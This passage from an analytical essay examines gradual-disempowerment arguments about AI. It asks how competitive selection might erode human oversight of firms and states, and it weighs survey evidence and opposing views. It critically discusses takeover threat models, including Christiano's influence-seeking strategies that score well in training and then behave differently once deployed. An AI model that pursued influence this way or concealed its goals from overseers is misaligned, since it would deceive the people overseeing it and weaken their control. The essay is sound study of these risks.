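Kulveit and colleagues also describe a limit on harmful ideas. An idea that ruined the community that held it tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. Fitness here means the survival of the community, not the number of people who adopt the idea. The limit no longer applies if AI systems can store and spread an idea without human hosts. It was probably weak anyway, since group extinction rates reported from New Guinea imply that selection between groups takes centuries to spread a useful custom.

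For states, the text supports measuring fitness by relative power. Kulveit and colleagues say that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give more power to AI. They don't say that the countries that fall behind will cease to exist, and few states have done so since 1945. Selection by survival could therefore do little to spread AI among governments in the near future.

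Rivalry can still make governments adopt technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. The change happens within states that survive. Their argument supports the claim that governments will feel pressure to use AI, but a government can respond by buying AI-guided weapons without letting AI choose its targets or write its laws.

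In their most extreme scenario, Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that pursue their own persistence and power with no regard for people. The scenario describes what such states would aim at, not what would make them successful. A state that pursued power above everything else might frighten its neighbours into allying against it and end up weaker.

### Production and influence

Critch's story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Companies that don't automate their decisions "begin to fall behind", so more companies automate. The most automated companies negotiate faster and trade increasingly with one another, and within a few years they replace nearly all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages. These companies produce large quantities of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they harm anyone. By the time people understand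 that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate to avoid being left behind. In the bank version, countries with strict regulations loosen them or "fall behind in significance". The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure to produce drives events. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one wanders off for a moment or a different person takes the lead.

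He describes the pressure as eliminating slow production processes, "such as humans". On that reading, fitness belongs to a way of producing things. A company that automates completely survives, but the human way of running it disappears, so the change would not appear in a list of bankruptcies.

A fully automated company that outproduces its rivals could still pay its profits to human owners or spend them on clean water. Competition works against this only if such spending slows the company's growth, and it matters by how much. Suppose two automated companies start out equal and each earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other gives people an amount equal to 1% of its capital each year. After 50 years, the generous company still has 39% of their combined capital. If it gave people 5%, it would have only about 9%. Critch's conclusion therefore holds only if serving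 people costs a lot, the competition lasts a very long time, or the less generous company can use its lead to take over the other.

The bearers of fitness in Christiano's argument have the least definite boundaries. They are influence-seeking patterns, which include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats, companies obsessed with growth, and strategies that an AI system acquires in training. He writes that such patterns tend to increase their influence and can come to dominate a system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". Seeking influence does not guarantee gaining it, since a bureaucrat who is obviously greedy for power may never get promoted. The same is true of self-preservation in Hendrycks's argument, where trying to survive does not guarantee survival.

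During training, success is a high score on the training objective. Christiano expects influence-seeking strategies to score well, because performing well is a good way to be put in charge of something. After release, success is influence itself, and the system may then have reason to behave differently. He doesn't know how often such strategies will arise, but thinks it very plausible that they will appear by default. Elsewhere in the essay he describes ordinary competition between countries. Some may try to slow the process down, but they will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

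### Surviving on a shrinking share

If fitness means survival, organisations with human oversight may still be fit. An insurer might charge $100 for a policy that costs $90 to provide with AI alone and $95 if a person reviews every claim. The insurer makes a profit either way, so by Alchian's standard it survives with or without human review.

The threshold can rise, however, if insurers without human review expand and the price falls to $92. A policy with human review then loses $3, so insurers that keep the review need customers who will pay extra for it or a law that requires it of every insurer. Under such a law, no insurer can offer the policy for less than $95, and the review no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage. Whether firms with human oversight can last depends on prices, customers and laws as well as on what AI can do.

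If fitness means a share of resources, firms that keep human oversight can become less fit even if they all survive. For example, in a hypothetical economy where no firm ever closes, firms that keep human oversight grow by 3% a year and firms that delegate to AI grow by 10%, so the share held by firms with oversight shrinks every year.

| Year | Sales of firms with oversight | Sales of delegating firms | Share of firms with oversight |
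|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 181 | 673 | 21% |
| 40 | 326 | 4,526 | 7% |

After 40 years of steady growth, the firms with oversight have more than tripled their sales, but they account for 7% of the economy, so suppliers, investors and politicians have much less reason to consider their wishes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome, which they call "relative disempowerment". People keep considerable wealth, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. The economy looks prosperous by the usual statistics. This outcome could arise through unequal growth alone, without any organisation failing.

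They also describe "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. A falling share can lead to this when people need something whose supply can't grow. Suppose the figures in the table are the spending controlled by people and by AI systems. With 326 instead of 100, people can buy more of anything that has become cheaper or more plentiful. But if both groups spend the same fraction of their money on land, people's share of the land falls from half to 7%. How much the loss of share harms people therefore depends on what they have to buy, and on whether property rights or rationing protect their access to it.

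### Spreading without an advantage

If fitness means being imitated, AI can spread among organisations without making any of them stronger. Kulveit and colleagues write that the short-term incentive to adopt AI systems comes from their "perceived value". A board may replace its analysts with AI because its competitors have done so or because investors expect it, just as a university may set up a planning office to look respectable.

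Firms disappointed by the results of this kind of imitation can change their minds only if the alternative still exists. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can replace them. If every law firm stopped training junior lawyers because it believed AI would soon do their work, there would be few experienced lawyers to hire ten years later, and a firm that found the AI disappointing might have to keep using it.

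A false belief can bring about the situation it describes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the standard example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think their bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He argues that the spread of AI will depend on how people interpret it as well as on what it can do. Beliefs could therefore speed its spread or, if people think AI is dangerous or useless, slow it even where AI would be profitable.

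### Do firms that use AI do better?

A researcher would test the selection step for firms by comparing companies that keep human oversight with those that have given it up. Several recent studies address the related question of whether firms that use or develop AI do better than others.

Executives reported little effect from AI up to the start of 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves may not have relied on it much, since average use was only 1.5 hours a week. According to NBER's summary of the survey, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the responses were collected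 between November 2025 and January 2026, and roughly 60% of executives expected no impact over the next three years.

Younger and more productive firms used AI more. This could mean that AI makes firms more productive, or that productive firms are quicker to try new tools. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Studies that measure how much firms invest in AI find larger differences. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked card and bill payments for AI to workforce records at 21,559 American firms. Those that spent most heavily on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, and entry-level jobs by 12%. Light users showed no statistically significant change. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens work for Ramp and Revelio Labs, which supplied the data. Heavy spending may also be partly a result of growth, since a firm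 that expects to expand has reason to buy more software and hire more people.

Employment is also an awkward measure of success for this argument. A firm that replaced half its staff with AI and doubled its sales would count as shrinking by that measure. The finding shows that heavy users of AI in this sample were not, on the whole, replacing their workers, but it can't show whether firms that did replace theirs gained customers.

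Productivity has a different weakness, which is that it can rise without a firm taking business from its competitors. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, summarises an August 2026 study by Tania Babina and colleagues that covers 2018 to 2024. Firms where the proportion of AI specialists in the workforce grew one standard deviation faster had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over six years, or about one point a year. They also had 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs and not only labour. But a firm that cuts its staff by 10% and keeps the same sales also raises its sales per worker, by 11%. And hiring AI specialists adds people to a firm, whatever work they later automate.

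*Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) uses 30 years of patents to study firms that invent AI. It finds that a firm's market value rises by $71 million on average after an AI patent, more than after any other kind of patent. Firms with AI patents also grew faster than firms with other innovations. The rise in value shows that investors expect profit, which fits the prediction that capital will flow towards AI. But a company that sells AI may prosper even if its customers gain nothing from it. The study finds no visible effect yet on the economy as a whole.

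These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different things. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that data on whether firms invent AI, use it, hire for it or impress investors with it can lead to different conclusions. Rice and Guerrini (2026) note in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* that experiments find large gains in tasks such as coding and customer support, but that these gains need not show up in results for whole firms. For example, a support team might answer twice as many questions without bringing in any new customers.

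The source of any gain also matters for the argument. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms used AI in a shallow way, mainly through subscriptions. Labour productivity rose mainly through innovation and demand, which suggests that staff cuts were not the main source of the gains, though executives at larger companies expected to reduce routine clerical jobs.

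The studies moderately support the view that firms that invest heavily in AI grow faster, but they provide little evidence about whether those firms last longer. The productivity study ends in 2024, and the executives who saw no effect were mostly looking back on less capable systems than firms can buy now, so these weak early effects are poor evidence that later effects will be weak.

### Using AI and removing oversight

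A firm can use AI for nearly everything and still keep people in charge. One bank might have AI prepare every loan decision for an officer to approve, while another lets the AI approve loans itself. A study of AI spending would count both as heavy users, but only the second has given up the control that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing.

Oversight could make a firm more or less competitive. In the insurance example, human review costs $5 a policy. If the AI makes one $100,000 mistake for every 10,000 policies, mistakes cost an average of $10 a policy, so a reviewer who catches all of them saves the insurer a net $5 a policy. If the AI improves until it makes a tenth as many mistakes, the review saves only $1 and still costs $5. Selection on profit would then favour dropping the review, even if mistakes also did harm that the insurer doesn't pay for. This is a plausible way for competition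 to erode oversight, but it depends on AI becoming reliable as well as fast.

The insurer could also review only the largest claims. Competition may favour such partial oversight over both full review and none, so a study that divided firms into "supervised" and "unsupervised" could miss the most successful policy. Kulveit and colleagues propose better indicators, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A researcher with such data could compare firms that use equally capable AI but differ in what they let it decide, and then follow their sales, profits and closures.

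### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, treating people as "relatively static onlookers". He argues that Kulveit and colleagues allow for positive feedback, in which each loss of human influence makes the next one easier, but not for negative feedback, in which the loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. Earlier changes in technology met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of the same reaction to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on its use.

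He also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both the technology and public discussion of it. He therefore expects societies to take different paths. Fear of very advanced AI might even change how it is developed before it exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

Opposition to AI matters in a selection explanation because it changes which traits are fit. If customers boycott companies that operate without human supervision, or courts make those companies pay for every mistake, delegating to AI becomes a disadvantage. A forecast is likely to be wrong if it holds the behaviour of customers, voters and courts fixed while everything else changes.

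The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive autonomy, and who say that it is still possible to intervene. Their text suggests a stronger reply, that opposition may happen and fail. Strikes work when employers need workers, and governments listen to taxpayers and soldiers partly because they depend on them. Each step towards automation weakens the threat of withholding labour, taxes or military service. A government with AI surveillance and automated police could stop a protest before it grew, without worrying that officers might refuse orders. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of that profit on changing laws and opinions.

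Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI companies and support people who have lost their jobs, people become dependent on the state while the state depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that restrictions on AI forgo economic value, so firms will try to evade them, and that countries which act alone may fall behind. This also answers the point about uneven diffusion, because selection needs differences between countries, and these exist when some countries restrict AI and others don't.

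The strength of this reply also depends on how fitness is measured. If a country only has to survive, it may restrict AI, grow slowly and still protect its citizens for generations. If its power relative to other countries matters, its restrictions last only until stronger countries can force it to drop them. Jedlička's case for regional differences is therefore more convincing where treaties or alliances protect slow-growing countries than where those countries have to protect themselves.

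Timing matters at least as much. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that today's protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacked. He also accepts that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's leverage comes from, unrest would then come at the worst time, because people who had already lost their jobs could not begin a revolt with a strike. A law passed while firms still employ people to check AI decisions would have those employees, their unions and their families to defend it.
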